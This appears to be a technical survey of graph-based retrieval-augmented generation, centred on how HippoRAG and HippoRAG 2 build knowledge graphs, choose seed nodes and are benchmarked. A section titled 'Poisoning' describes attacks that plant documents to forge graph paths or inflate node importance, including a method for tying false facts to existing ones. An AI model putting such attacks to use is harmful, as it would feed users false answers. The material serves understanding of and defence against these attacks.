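# Graph-based retrieval for language models: how the graph is built and searched, and how it can be poisoned

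## Why retrieval uses graphs, and how it is tested

Graph-based retrieval is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the practice of fetching text from an external collection and giving it to a large language model along with a question. A program first turns the collection into a network of people, places and things, joined by the relations that the documents describe, and then searches the network for material relevant to the question. HippoRAG and its successor HippoRAG 2, both led by researchers at Ohio State University, use the network to rank passages. Two other well-known systems, LightRAG and Microsoft's GraphRAG, give the model relations from the network or machine-written summaries of it.

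### Ordinary retrieval

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced RAG under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words. For each question, a retriever picked out a few chunks, and a generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, wrote an answer from the question and the chunks. On a set of real search queries, the system gave the expected answer word for word 44.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% for the best model that answered from its parameters alone. Replacing the collection of chunks with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining.

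Lewis and colleagues used a dense retriever. In dense retrieval, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a fixed-size list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system does this once for the whole collection. It then converts each incoming question into a vector and ranks the passages by their similarity to it. Lewis and colleagues measured similarity by the inner product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. Many systems use the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is the inner product divided by both vectors' lengths. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) had shown in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* that a dense retriever could beat a strong keyword search by 9 to 19 percentage points in accuracy over the top 20 passages. Dense retrieval has since become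 the default, and "ordinary retrieval" means dense retrieval from here on.

### Where it fails

Embedding-based retrieval can miss connections between passages because the model encodes each passage separately. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a search for a Stanford professor who works on the neuroscience of Alzheimer's disease. Thomas Südhof fits, but suppose that one passage places him at Stanford, another connects him with Alzheimer's, and no passage mentions both. Neither passage's vector records that the two passages are about the same man. The first therefore matches the query about as well as a passage about any other Stanford professor, of whom there may be thousands, and the second about as well as a passage about any other Alzheimer's researcher.

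On this question, ColBERTv2, a strong retriever at the time, ranked three other Stanford scientists at the top, while HippoRAG ranked Südhof first. The example only illustrates the method, because the researchers built the question and its collection by hand and show only four such cases. HippoRAG ranked the passage it needed third in one of the other cases and fourth in another.

Instead of using a graph, a system can search more than once. IRCoT does this by alternating retrieval with steps of written reasoning, and it works well when the question has a single path to follow. To find the district where the Portuguese footballer Alhandra was born, it can look up his birthplace (Vila Franca de Xira) and then that town's district (Lisbon). The Stanford question has no such path, so a step-by-step search would have to go through the professors or the Alzheimer's researchers one at a time. IRCoT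 ended with the same three wrong names as ColBERTv2. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call the footballer's case path-following and the professor's case path-finding.

Ordinary retrieval also has a mathematical limit. In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) showed that the length of the vectors limits which combinations of documents a search can return. According to the review *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), this means that for any fixed length, there are sets of top documents that no question vector can retrieve. Weller and colleagues found the limit even when they fitted the vectors directly to the test data, so better training will not remove it. They also built LIMIT, a test with very simple questions, and the best embedding models failed it.

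Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, constructed cases in which one vector per text must grow exponentially long to rank the right documents first, while several vectors per text need only polynomial size. This result is an argument for more vectors, and it supports graphs less than it might seem to. ColBERTv2 already stores many vectors for each passage, but it still missed Südhof because extra vectors cannot add a fact that the passage does not contain. The case for graphs rests on facts scattered over several texts. Ordinary retrieval does not have this problem when one passage states everything.

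### What the graph adds

A knowledge graph is a network whose nodes are entities or phrases and whose edges are relations between them. Each fact is stored as a triple of subject, relation and object. HippoRAG extracted (Alhandra, born in, Vila Franca de Xira) from the passage about the footballer and (Vila Franca de Xira, is a municipality in, Lisbon District) from the passage about the town. The two triples share a node, so the graph contains a path from Alhandra to Lisbon District that neither passage's vector could represent.

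Before any question arrives, a language model extracts triples from every passage, and the system links phrases whose embeddings suggest they mean the same thing. For each question, the system then chooses seed nodes, the starting points that best match the question's wording. In the professor example, these are Stanford and Alzheimer's. Next, it ranks the passages by their connection to the seeds. HippoRAG does this with personalised PageRank, a score from a random walk that keeps restarting at the seeds. Südhof scores well because he is close to both. Finally, the language model reads the top passages and answers the question.

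### The test sets

The footballer and professor examples are both multi-hop questions, which require facts from two or more passages to answer. Papers in this field repeatedly use three public collections of such questions.

The oldest is *HotpotQA*, for which Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions, mostly about pairs of Wikipedia articles joined by a hyperlink. To find the birth date of Radiohead's singer, for instance, one must first learn that the singer is Thom Yorke. Yang and colleagues call Yorke the bridge entity. Other questions compare two things, such as the home countries of Iron Maiden and AC/DC. In the standard version, each question comes with the two paragraphs it needs and eight distractors, which look relevant but do not help.

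HotpotQA is easier than it looks because a model can answer some of its questions without completing every step. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, give the example of a question about the satirical novel for which the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* was best known. The accompanying paragraphs mention only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model doesn't need to identify the author. Trivedi and colleagues argue that if a model gets each step right with probability p, it answers a question of k steps with probability at most p^k, whereas a model that jumps straight to the last step succeeds with a probability that does not shrink as k grows. If p is 0.8 and there are four steps, a model that follows every step succeeds at most 41% of the time, so a shortcut that works half the time does better. Their dataset, also called MuSiQue, is designed to prevent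 such shortcuts.

MuSiQue is the most informative of the three sets because of how its questions were filtered. Trivedi and colleagues built about 25,000 questions of two to four steps from single-fact questions, joining two only if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. They then blanked out that entity and dropped the second question if trained models could still answer it, which left only 26.5% of the second questions.

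The third and largest dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has 192,606 questions. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, generated them from templates, using Wikipedia text and Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. One question is about the paternal grandfather of John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. It comes from two triples with the relation "father", which a logical rule merges into one. A dataset built from a knowledge graph suits systems that build one, and Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute part of HippoRAG's large gain on 2WikiMultiHopQA to the dataset's focus on entities. Large gains on this dataset alone therefore deserve some suspicion. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are both still in use, for example in *ConRAG* (2026), a paper on inferring multi-hop relations.

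Researchers use two sets of single-fact questions to check that a graph does not make simple lookups worse. For *Natural Questions* (2019), Kwiatkowski and colleagues took anonymised queries from Google's search engine and had annotators mark the answer, if there was one, on a Wikipedia page from the top results. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, which has 14,000 questions made from Wikidata triples, many of them about little-known entities. Retrieval helps most with these entities. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular ones, a version of GPT-3 answered 19% correctly from its parameters, and a far smaller model with retrieval did better. For well-known entities, retrieved text sometimes made large models' answers worse.

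### The measures

Researchers score retrieval and answers separately. The usual measure for retrieval is recall@k, the share of the needed passages that appear among the top k results. The footballer's question needs two passages, the one about Alhandra and the one about Vila Franca de Xira. HippoRAG's first five results were Alhandra, Vila Franca de Xira, Portugal, Huguenots and East Timor. Both needed passages are included, so recall@5 is 2/2, or 1, and the other three don't lower the score. If the passage about Vila Franca de Xira had come sixth, recall@5 would have been 1/2.

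Papers report recall as an average over all questions. This can overstate how useful a retriever is for multi-hop questions, where half the evidence is often no use. ColBERTv2 reached a recall@5 of 49.2% on MuSiQue, but it retrieved every needed passage for only 16.1% of the questions.

The two standard measures for scoring answers come from *SQuAD* (2016), an earlier reading-comprehension test. Exact match is the share of answers identical to an accepted answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of words in the system's answer that are also in the accepted answer) and recall (the share of words in the accepted answer that are also in the system's answer). If the accepted answer is "Barack Obama" and the system gives "President Barack Obama", precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8, while exact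 match is 0.

F1 can give a wrong answer a high score. The 7th Earl's grandfather was John Cecil, 5th Earl of Exeter. A system that stopped one step early and named the father, John Cecil, 6th Earl of Exeter, would match five of the six words in the right answer and score 0.83. A score of 100 is also not a realistic ceiling, since people averaged 78.0 on MuSiQue when Trivedi and colleagues tested them.

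Another complication is that the answering model has usually seen Wikipedia in training. For *From RAG to Memory*, the paper that introduced HippoRAG 2, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 questions from each set and also ran them without retrieval, using the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

| Test set | Facts needed | Passages in the collection | F1 with no retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
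| Natural Questions | one | 9,633 | 54.9 |
| PopQA | one | 8,676 | 32.5 |
| MuSiQue | two to four | 11,656 | 26.1 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | two or four | 6,119 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA | two | 9,811 | 47.3 |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the model gets about half the credit without reading any passages, and newer models have probably memorised more of the answers. Recall@k does not have this problem, which is a good reason to look at it first when comparing retrievers. The collections are also small. Each multi-hop collection pools the needed passages and distractors for the sampled questions. The largest collection in the table has under 12,000 passages, whereas Lewis and colleagues searched 21 million. In the first HippoRAG paper, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues list performance on much larger collections as unproven.

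### Poisoning

All these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the documents. In corpus poisoning, an attacker inserts or alters documents so that the system built on them gives wrong answers. The attacker does not need to change the model, but Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a planted text works only if the retriever returns it for the targeted question and it then misleads the model. The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the attack achieves its aim. Papers define that aim differently, and the definition affects the rate. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) counts disrupted answers separately from answers that contain the attacker's own value, and for its graph attack the first figure is about three times the second.

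Graphs change how planted text can affect retrieval. *Making Theft Useless* (2026) describes poisoning a knowledge graph to create false paths between facts or to make chosen nodes look more important than they are. Both attacks exploit the links that make the graph useful. The passage about Vila Franca de Xira ranks high, though it never mentions Alhandra, because an extracted relation leads to it. A planted document that gave Alhandra a different birthplace would produce a relation of the same form, and the search would follow that one too.

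Attackers also need their text to connect to the rest of the graph. According to *KEPo* (2026), poison text written for ordinary RAG tends to end up in isolated pieces of the graph, which rank low in retrieval. The paper's proposed attack avoids this by fabricating a path from facts already in the graph to the false one.

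## Turning text into a knowledge graph

HippoRAG builds its graph one passage at a time. A language model extracts triples from each passage by open information extraction, which means it can use whatever relation the text suggests, such as "is a municipality in", instead of choosing from a fixed list of relation types.

Some systems instead restrict the model to a fixed list of entity and relation types. *From Document Silos to Process Intelligence* (Amirmoshiri, Sahneh and Jangjou, 2026) describes a graph of drug-manufacturing reports at Sanofi that allows five types of entity, such as chemical substances and equipment, and eight types of relation. A fixed list keeps a graph tidy, but someone has to write it for each field, and there is no obvious list for a collection as varied as Wikipedia.

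### From a passage to its triples

In the first of HippoRAG's four indexing steps, a language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo in the main experiments) lists the named entities in a passage, including dates. In the second, the same model receives the passage and that list, and writes the triples. Its instructions are to include at least one listed entity, and preferably two, in each triple, and to use names in place of pronouns. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues found that this two-step prompt struck a good balance between favouring named entities and letting general concepts into the graph.

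Third, an embedding model converts every phrase in the graph into a vector, and the system adds a synonym edge between any two phrases whose cosine similarity is above 0.8. The researchers tuned this threshold on 100 training questions from MuSiQue. Fourth, the system counts how often each phrase appears in each passage and stores the counts in a matrix with one row per phrase and one column per passage. HippoRAG's search scores phrases, and the matrix is used to convert those scores into passage scores.

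The passage about the footballer Alhandra is a single sentence. It gives his full name, his date and place of birth, his nickname and his nationality, and adds that he is retired and played mainly at left back, sometimes in midfield. The model listed six entities and then wrote six triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Luís Miguel Assunção Joaquim | is also known as | Alhandra |
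| Alhandra | born on | 5 March 1979 |
| Alhandra | born in | Lisbon |
| Alhandra | born in | Vila Franca de Xira |
| Alhandra | is | Portuguese |
| Alhandra | is a | footballer |

The result is a star of seven nodes, with Alhandra at the centre. Six are the listed entities, and the seventh, "footballer", is a general concept that the model added in the second step. No triple includes his retirement or his playing positions, so the graph omits them.

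The passage about Vila Franca de Xira produced nine triples. Two of its phrases, "Vila Franca de Xira" and "Lisbon", also occur in the footballer's triples. Because the spelling is identical, each phrase is a single node that joins the two passages. Phrases that nearly match, such as "Lisbon" and "Lisbon District", get a synonym edge only if their vectors are similar enough. In the matrix, the row for "Vila Franca de Xira" has a 1 in the column for the footballer's passage and a 2 in the column for the town's passage, which mentions the name twice.

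One of the nine triples is wrong. The passage says that French followers of Afonso Henriques, Portugal's first king, founded the town around 1200, but the model attached the year to the king, as if he had been Portugal's first king in 1200. Another triple has a whole clause as its object, "founded by French followers of Afonso Henriques". Other passages are unlikely to contain that exact phrase, so the node probably doesn't connect to them. Neither flaw affects the question about Alhandra's birthplace, which needs only the triple that places the town in Lisbon District.

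### More similarity edges than facts

HippoRAG extracted 107,448 different triples from MuSiQue's 11,656 passages, or about nine per passage. It then added 191,636 synonym edges between phrases to which the embedding model ColBERTv2 gave similar vectors. Nearly two-thirds of the graph's links are therefore based on similarity between phrases and aren't stated in any passage. In HippoRAG 2, which uses a larger embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, synonym edges outnumber extracted triples by eight to one.

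| MuSiQue graph | HippoRAG | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Embedding model | ColBERTv2 | NV-Embed-v2 |
| Phrase nodes | 91,729 | 85,288 |
| Passage nodes | none | 11,656 |
| Extracted facts | 107,448 | 140,830 |
| Synonym edges | 191,636 | 1,125,951 |
| Edges from passages to phrases | none | 132,586 |

Both systems use a similarity threshold of 0.8, but embedding models spread their scores differently, so the same threshold can produce more synonym edges with one model than with another. In the first HippoRAG paper, ColBERTv2 produced 82,526 synonym edges on 2WikiMultiHopQA, while Contriever, an older embedding model, produced 146,020. On MuSiQue, however, ColBERTv2 produced more.

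A denser graph doesn't necessarily contain more facts, because many of its edges may only link synonyms. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025) reports that HippoRAG 2 builds much denser graphs than other systems, with 598 nodes and 3,979 edges for every 10,000 tokens of medical text, and credits this density with better retrieval. On MuSiQue, however, four-fifths of HippoRAG 2's edges are synonym edges.

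A synonym edge leaves both phrases in the graph, but many other systems merge names they classify as synonyms into one node. In the Sanofi graph, "acetonitrile", "MeCN" and "ACN" all become one node. Amirmoshiri and colleagues reduced 3,236 mentions to 537 entities this way. Exact names, known aliases and a hand-made table of chemical synonyms accounted for 88.8% of the merges, while embedding similarity, with a stricter threshold of 0.92, accounted for only 2%.

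Merging on similarity alone is riskier. In *ATOM*, Lairgi, Moncla and colleagues (2025) present a system that builds graphs of dated facts and merges entities above a similarity of 0.8, and they warn that it can merge different things with similar names, such as GPT-5 and GPT-3.5. The same error would do less damage in HippoRAG, because a false synonym edge lets the search stray from one node to the other but leaves each with its own facts. An attacker can also disrupt name matching by changing how a document writes a name.

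### Passages as nodes

Short phrases connect passages well because they leave out context. A "Lisbon" node can link a footballer to a town only because it records nothing else about either. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues call this the concept-context tradeoff, and the first HippoRAG lost considerable context. For example, a search for a left back from Vila Franca de Xira would find no node for his position, even though the passage states it.

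In the first HippoRAG paper, the system averaged the graph's passage scores with those of ordinary retrieval when a name in the question had no close match among the nodes. This raised recall@5 on MuSiQue from 51.9% to 54.8% with ColBERTv2, but lowered recall@5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 89.5% to 87.2% with Contriever. The two searches also remained separate, so the graph search could not use a passage found by ordinary retrieval to reach its neighbours.

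HippoRAG 2 makes each passage a node and links it by a "contains" edge to every phrase extracted from it. The footballer's passage would become a node with seven such edges. This node has its own vector, computed from the full sentence, so his position can count towards a match. A search can start at this passage and continue through "Vila Franca de Xira" to the passage about the town. Passage nodes also replace the matrix, since the search scores passages directly. Adding them requires no further calls to the language model.

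### What each part adds to retrieval

Both HippoRAG papers measured these choices by changing one part at a time. The table shows recall@5 in percent.

| Version | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 51.9 | 89.1 | 77.7 | 72.9 |
| with Llama-3.1-70B as extractor | 53.7 | 85.3 | 78.6 | 72.5 |
| with Llama-3.1-8B as extractor | 51.9 | 77.5 | 75.1 | 67.8 |
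| with REBEL as extractor | 39.6 | 76.5 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| without synonym edges | 50.2 | 85.6 | 75.7 | 70.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 74.7 | 90.4 | 96.3 | 87.1 |
| without passage nodes | 63.7 | 90.3 | 88.9 | 81.0 |

The choice of extractor matters most. REBEL, an older kind of model trained specifically to extract relations, produced about half as many triples as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The graph it built from MuSiQue has 269 distinct relations, compared with 21,714 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues attribute REBEL's poor results to a bias against general concepts, which leaves many useful links out of the graph. Searching its graph did worse than ColBERTv2 without a graph, which averaged 65.6% on the same three test sets. Searching the graph built by Llama-3.1-8B beat ColBERTv2 by only about two points.

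Synonym edges add 2.4 points on average, a modest gain for the most common kind of edge. They help most on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where most of the relevant phrases are names. The HippoRAG 2 ablations did not test synonym edges, so it is unclear whether the more than one million on MuSiQue help, or whether a stricter threshold would work as well.

Passage nodes add 6.1 points on average. The gain is 11 points on MuSiQue and 7.4 on HotpotQA, but only 0.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where names matter more than context. Part of this gain comes from the search rather than the graph itself, because removing the passage nodes also removes starting points for the search.

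### Missing and mistaken facts

The extractors' main weakness is that they miss facts. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues annotated 20 MuSiQue passages with 239 correct triples and scored each extractor against them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a precision of 68.4% and a recall of 55.2%, so it missed nearly half of the facts. It did much worse on long passages, with an F1 of 53.9 on the ten longest and 71.8 on the ten shortest. It failed to extract the title from a passage about the song "Don't Let Me Wait Too Long". In a passage about Jefferson Davis, it missed the years of the Mexican–American War, which the question asked for. The researchers blamed missing or incorrect triples for 28 of 100 errors they examined on MuSiQue.

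These extraction scores predict retrieval quality only roughly. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a higher F1 than Llama-3.1-70B (61.1 against 57.6), but retrieval was about equally good with either. REBEL's F1 was only 2.9, but its graph still reached an average recall@5 of 58.4%. A graph can evidently help find passages through the names it contains, even when the relations between them are poorly extracted.

Newer models extract more. *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?* (2025) found GPT-5.4 the best of the models it tested on accuracy, comprehensiveness and relevance. GPT-5.4 also wrote the most triples per chunk of text, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite were more selective and missed more. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes produced malformed output, so the program that read it lost some triples.

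Gaps caused fewer visible problems in HippoRAG 2. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 questions for which the top five results lacked at least one needed passage. In only 2% of these cases, no phrase from any needed passage was within one hop of the nodes linked to the question. They take this as a sign that their graphs contain most of the useful information. The test is lenient, though, because a node in the MuSiQue graph has about 29 edges on average, and a single phrase from one needed passage is enough to pass, even if the graph lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

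False triples are less common than missing ones. About a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's triples did not match the annotations, but an unmatched triple can still be true. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a paper about AI research agents, reports a more direct check of 6,014 extracted triples against their source text, which found problems in only 2.4%. Most of these were related to the text but not directly stated in it, and 0.65% of all triples had no basis in the text.

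Some of the rarer extraction errors reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, *LinearRAG* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an extractor may turn a statement that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for relativity into a triple saying that he did. HippoRAG is partly protected because it uses triples only to find passages, and the language model that answers the question reads the original text. LightRAG is less protected because it gives the extracted relations to the model.

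Another approach is to check the extractor's output before storing it. *post-graph-rag* (Rajah, 2026) describes a system that rejects vague relations such as "relates to", pronouns used as names, and bare quantities. HippoRAG prompts the model to replace pronouns, but its indexing steps include no such check. Its graph for Vila Franca de Xira has a node for the town's area, "318.19 km2", which Rajah's rules would exclude.

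### What indexing costs

Ordinary retrieval only computes a vector for each passage, whereas HippoRAG also runs a language model on every one. In the first paper, ColBERTv2 indexed 10,000 passages in seven minutes. HippoRAG took an hour with GPT-3.5 Turbo and cost $15 in fees, or $8 with a later version of the model. With Llama-3.1-70B, it avoided the fees but took a little over four hours on four H100 GPUs.

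Cheaper models have since reduced the price of indexing. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues spent less than $2 indexing MuSiQue's 11,656 passages for HippoRAG 2 with GPT-4o-mini, using a discounted service that returns results within 24 hours. With Llama-3.3-70B on four H100 GPUs, indexing took about 1.1 seconds per passage, or three and a half hours in total. At these rates, indexing the 21 million chunks that Lewis and colleagues searched would cost up to about $3,600 with GPT-4o-mini, or take almost nine months on the four GPUs.

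HippoRAG 2 also uses few tokens for a graph system. On MuSiQue, it used 9.2 million input tokens and 3.0 million output tokens, while LightRAG used 68.5 million and 18.3 million. GraphRAG, which also summarises clusters of entities, used 115.5 million and 36.1 million. RAPTOR, which summarises groups of passages without extracting triples, used 1.7 million and 0.2 million.

### Building the graph without relations

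LinearRAG does not use a language model for indexing. A program splits each passage into sentences at punctuation marks, and spaCy, a standard language-processing library, finds the named entities. The graph has nodes for entities, sentences and passages, and its only edges link an entity to the sentences and passages that mention it. Zhuang and colleagues argue that shared entities are enough to connect passages, and that the answering model can read the relations in the original text. Adding a passage requires adding only its own sentences, entities and edges, so the computation needed for indexing grows in proportion to the size of the collection.

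On 2WikiMultiHopQA, LinearRAG built its index in 250 seconds, compared with 936 for HippoRAG and 1,147 for HippoRAG 2. It also gave more correct answers than either on all three multi-hop test sets, as judged by GPT-4o-mini:

| Correct answers (%) | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearRAG | 37.0 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 35.0 | 55.0 | 64.3 |
| HippoRAG | 24.1 | 59.9 | 59.3 |

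This is good evidence that a useful graph doesn't need extracted relations, but it doesn't show that relations are worthless. LinearRAG also searches differently, comparing the question with every sentence and using the scores to decide which entities to follow. Its sentences therefore partly replace the triples that HippoRAG uses. That may be why it succeeds with little more than named entities, while REBEL's graph, which also lacked general concepts, did badly. The comparison also used a small embedding model for every system, whereas HippoRAG 2's published results come from the much larger NV-Embed-v2.

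A drawback of leaving out relations is that different names for the same entity may not be linked directly. LinearRAG's graph has no synonym edges, so "Charles Babbage" and "C. Babbage" would be separate nodes, connected only through sentences or passages that mention both, or through other entities mentioned alongside each.

### Extracting the same text twice

A language model can extract different facts from the same text each time it reads it. Lairgi and colleagues ran the same prompt three times on the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles about COVID-19, using GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. They compared two runs by dividing the number of facts found in both by the number found in either. The second and third runs each scored about 0.21 against the first. At that score, two runs that produced ten facts each would share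 only three or four. The comparison is strict, because each fact includes a triple and its start and end dates, and a difference in any part can make it count as a new fact.

ATOM reduces the variation by first rewriting each paragraph as short statements with one fact each. Extraction from these statements scored 0.55 and 0.53, or about seven facts in common out of ten. It also found 72% of the correct facts (ignoring dates), compared with 40.5% from whole paragraphs, although precision fell from 66.7% to 57.2%. A language model also writes the short statements, but the researchers repeated only the extraction, so the whole process probably varies more than extraction alone.

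Some material gives steadier results. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when claims were extracted three times from the same written reasoning by AI models, the average overlap was 0.79 for one model's reasoning and 0.89 for another's. In the Sanofi project, Amirmoshiri and colleagues extracted 94 and then 91 entities from one document at a temperature of 0.2, and 83 and then 86 at temperature 0. Although the totals were similar, the descriptions of the entities and their links to the text changed between runs. The researchers suspect that the remaining variation comes from the service that runs the model, which the temperature setting does not control.

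The variation can change how many questions a system answers correctly. Rajah tested post-graph-rag on 20 questions from LongMemEval, a test of memory for long conversations. The basic version scored 60% on one graph and 70% on another built from the same text. One change to the ranking method appeared to lower the score by five points when each version of the system got a newly built graph, but raised it by ten when all versions used the same graph. Repeated runs on a fixed graph agreed in all 80 comparisons, so the differences came from extraction. Ten points is only two answers out of 20, but Rajah is right to recommend building the graph once and testing every version on it.

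That remedy works for removing synonym edges or passage nodes, because neither change requires a new extraction, but it can't work for comparing extractors, because each one has to build its own graph. The first HippoRAG paper gives a single score for each extractor. REBEL's 14.5-point deficit is probably too large to be due to chance in one run, but the 0.4-point difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1-70B is no reason to prefer either.

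## Linking a question to starting points in the graph

HippoRAG 2's graph for MuSiQue has 85,288 phrase nodes, and each search starts from at most five of them. The first HippoRAG chose its starting nodes by looking for the names in the question. HippoRAG 2 instead looks for facts that resemble the question, and undoing this change removes most of its advantage over the first version.

### Matching the names in a question

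In HippoRAG, a language model lists the named entities in the question. An embedding model converts each name into a vector, and the system picks the node whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to it. For "In which district was Alhandra born?", the only name is "Alhandra", and the graph has a node with exactly that name. The system matches every name to a node, even if the closest one is a poor match, such as "Stanford Medical Center" for "Stanford".

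This method ignores everything in the question except the names. One MuSiQue question asks when an internet browser's version of Windows 8 became accessible. The model listed only "Windows 8", so the search didn't take browsers into account. Another asks about the person who discovered that each element's atoms have a unique number of protons. Starting from "protons" alone, HippoRAG retrieved passages about uranium and nuclear weapons, while ColBERTv2, which used the whole question, found the passage on atomic numbers. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues examined 100 HippoRAG errors on MuSiQue and attributed 48 to this limitation, compared with 28 to missing or incorrect triples.

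Ignoring context can also help. A question about the region where the boxer Sergio Villanueva was born also mentions a navigator who explored its coast. ColBERTv2 returned passages about navigators and exploration, but HippoRAG found the passage about Villanueva.

Another limitation of entity matching is that a multi-hop question usually names only the first entity in its chain. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) describes a graph system that makes no language-model calls during retrieval. It reports that MuSiQue questions name the entity of the first needed passage 83% of the time, that of the second 36% of the time, and those of the third and fourth 28% of the time. The graph search has to find the entities that the question doesn't name.

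### Giving rare names more weight

HippoRAG first gives its seed nodes equal weights. It then multiplies each weight by the node's specificity, which is 1 divided by the number of passages that contain the node's phrase. This favors rarer phrases, which are better clues because they narrow the search to fewer passages. Suppose the seeds are "Stanford", which occurs in 10 passages, and "Alzheimer's", which occurs in 40. Their weights are multiplied by 0.1 and 0.025, so Stanford gets 80% of the total.

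Keyword search engines use a similar measure, inverse document frequency, which also favours rare words but requires the total number of passages in the collection, whereas node specificity needs only a count stored with each node. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues modelled HippoRAG on the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, and thought a brain could more plausibly use a local signal like this. They acknowledge that an ordinary computer could easily look up the total.

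Removing node specificity lowered HippoRAG's average recall@5 on the three multi-hop sets from 72.9% to 70.9%. The loss was 4.0 points on HotpotQA and 1.7 on MuSiQue, but only 0.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The HippoRAG paper suggests that the names in 2WikiMultiHopQA differ little in how informative they are, so weighting them differently has little effect.

Dividing by the number of passages penalises common names heavily. A name found in 1,000 passages gets a hundredth of the weight of a name found in ten. *TERAG* (2025) also uses the inverse of a node's frequency, combined with the node's similarity to the question. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) applies a gentler penalty to nodes that represent general types, dividing by the logarithm of the number of links plus one. A node with 1,000 links would then get about a third of the weight of a node with ten.

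### Matching the whole question

One way to keep the context is to convert the whole question into a vector and compare it with every node. When Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues tried this in HippoRAG 2, average recall@5 was 59.6%, compared with 74.6% for entity matching. They attribute the lower recall to a difference in granularity between the question, which is a full sentence, and the nodes, which are usually short phrases. Entity matching avoids this mismatch by comparing short phrases with each other.

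Their example question, "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?", shows the problem. Its vector has to represent a person, a birthplace and a county at once, and no single node combines them.

HippoRAG 2 compares the question with triples, each of which is a short statement with some context. For a question about Erik Hort's birthplace, the triple (Erik Hort, born in, Montebello) matches both the person and the birth. It also supplies "Montebello", which the question does not contain. Matching triples can thus complete the first step of a chain before the graph search begins. If the question asks for a single fact, this matching may even find the answer. For a question about where the Indian politician I. P. Paul was born, one matching triple linked him to Thrissur, the correct city.

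Some systems avoid the granularity problem by using longer nodes. *GAAMA* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, stores facts, reflections and episodes as nodes, and chooses seeds directly by their similarity to the question. *AtomicRAG* (2026) matches small units of text to the question and also looks for the entities named in the question. It multiplies the weights of the text units by 0.1, so the entities have more influence on where the search starts.

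### Filtering the triples

Selecting triples by similarity alone often returns the right kind of fact about the wrong thing. HippoRAG 2's filter prompt includes a worked example in which the question asks for the birthday of the director of the film *The Ancestor*. Four of the five candidate triples give the birth dates of other directors. The only useful triple contains no date, but it states that Guido Brignone directed the film, so the search can then look for his birthday.

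To remove such distractions, HippoRAG 2 selects seeds in four steps:

1. The embedding model finds the five triples most similar to the question.
2. A language model reads the question and the five triples, and keeps up to four that are relevant. It may not write new triples, but it can return an empty list.
3. The system scores each phrase in the remaining triples by averaging the scores of the triples that contain it.
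4. The system keeps at most five phrases as seeds, with these averages as their weights. Every passage node is also a seed, but with a much smaller weight.

If the filter returns an empty list, HippoRAG 2 skips the graph search and uses the results of ordinary retrieval. The first HippoRAG had no such fallback by default. The filter adds no language-model calls compared with HippoRAG, which already used one to list the names in each question. *AGRAG* (2025) also matches triples by similarity and filters them with a language model before running personalised PageRank.

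For the question about Erik Hort, an American soccer player, the embedding model returned these five triples:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Kept by the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erik Hort | born in | Montebello | yes |
| Erik Hort | born in | New York | yes |
| Erik Hort | is a | American | no |
| Erik Hort | born on | February 16, 1987 | no |
| Erik Hort | is a | Soccer player | no |

The Montebello triple scored 1.0 and the New York triple 0.989. "Montebello" and "New York" each occur in only one of the remaining triples, so each takes that triple's score as its weight. "Erik Hort" occurs in both, so its weight is the average, (1.0 + 0.989) / 2, or about 0.995. The system appears to scale the scores so that the best triple gets 1.0, even if it doesn't match the question perfectly.

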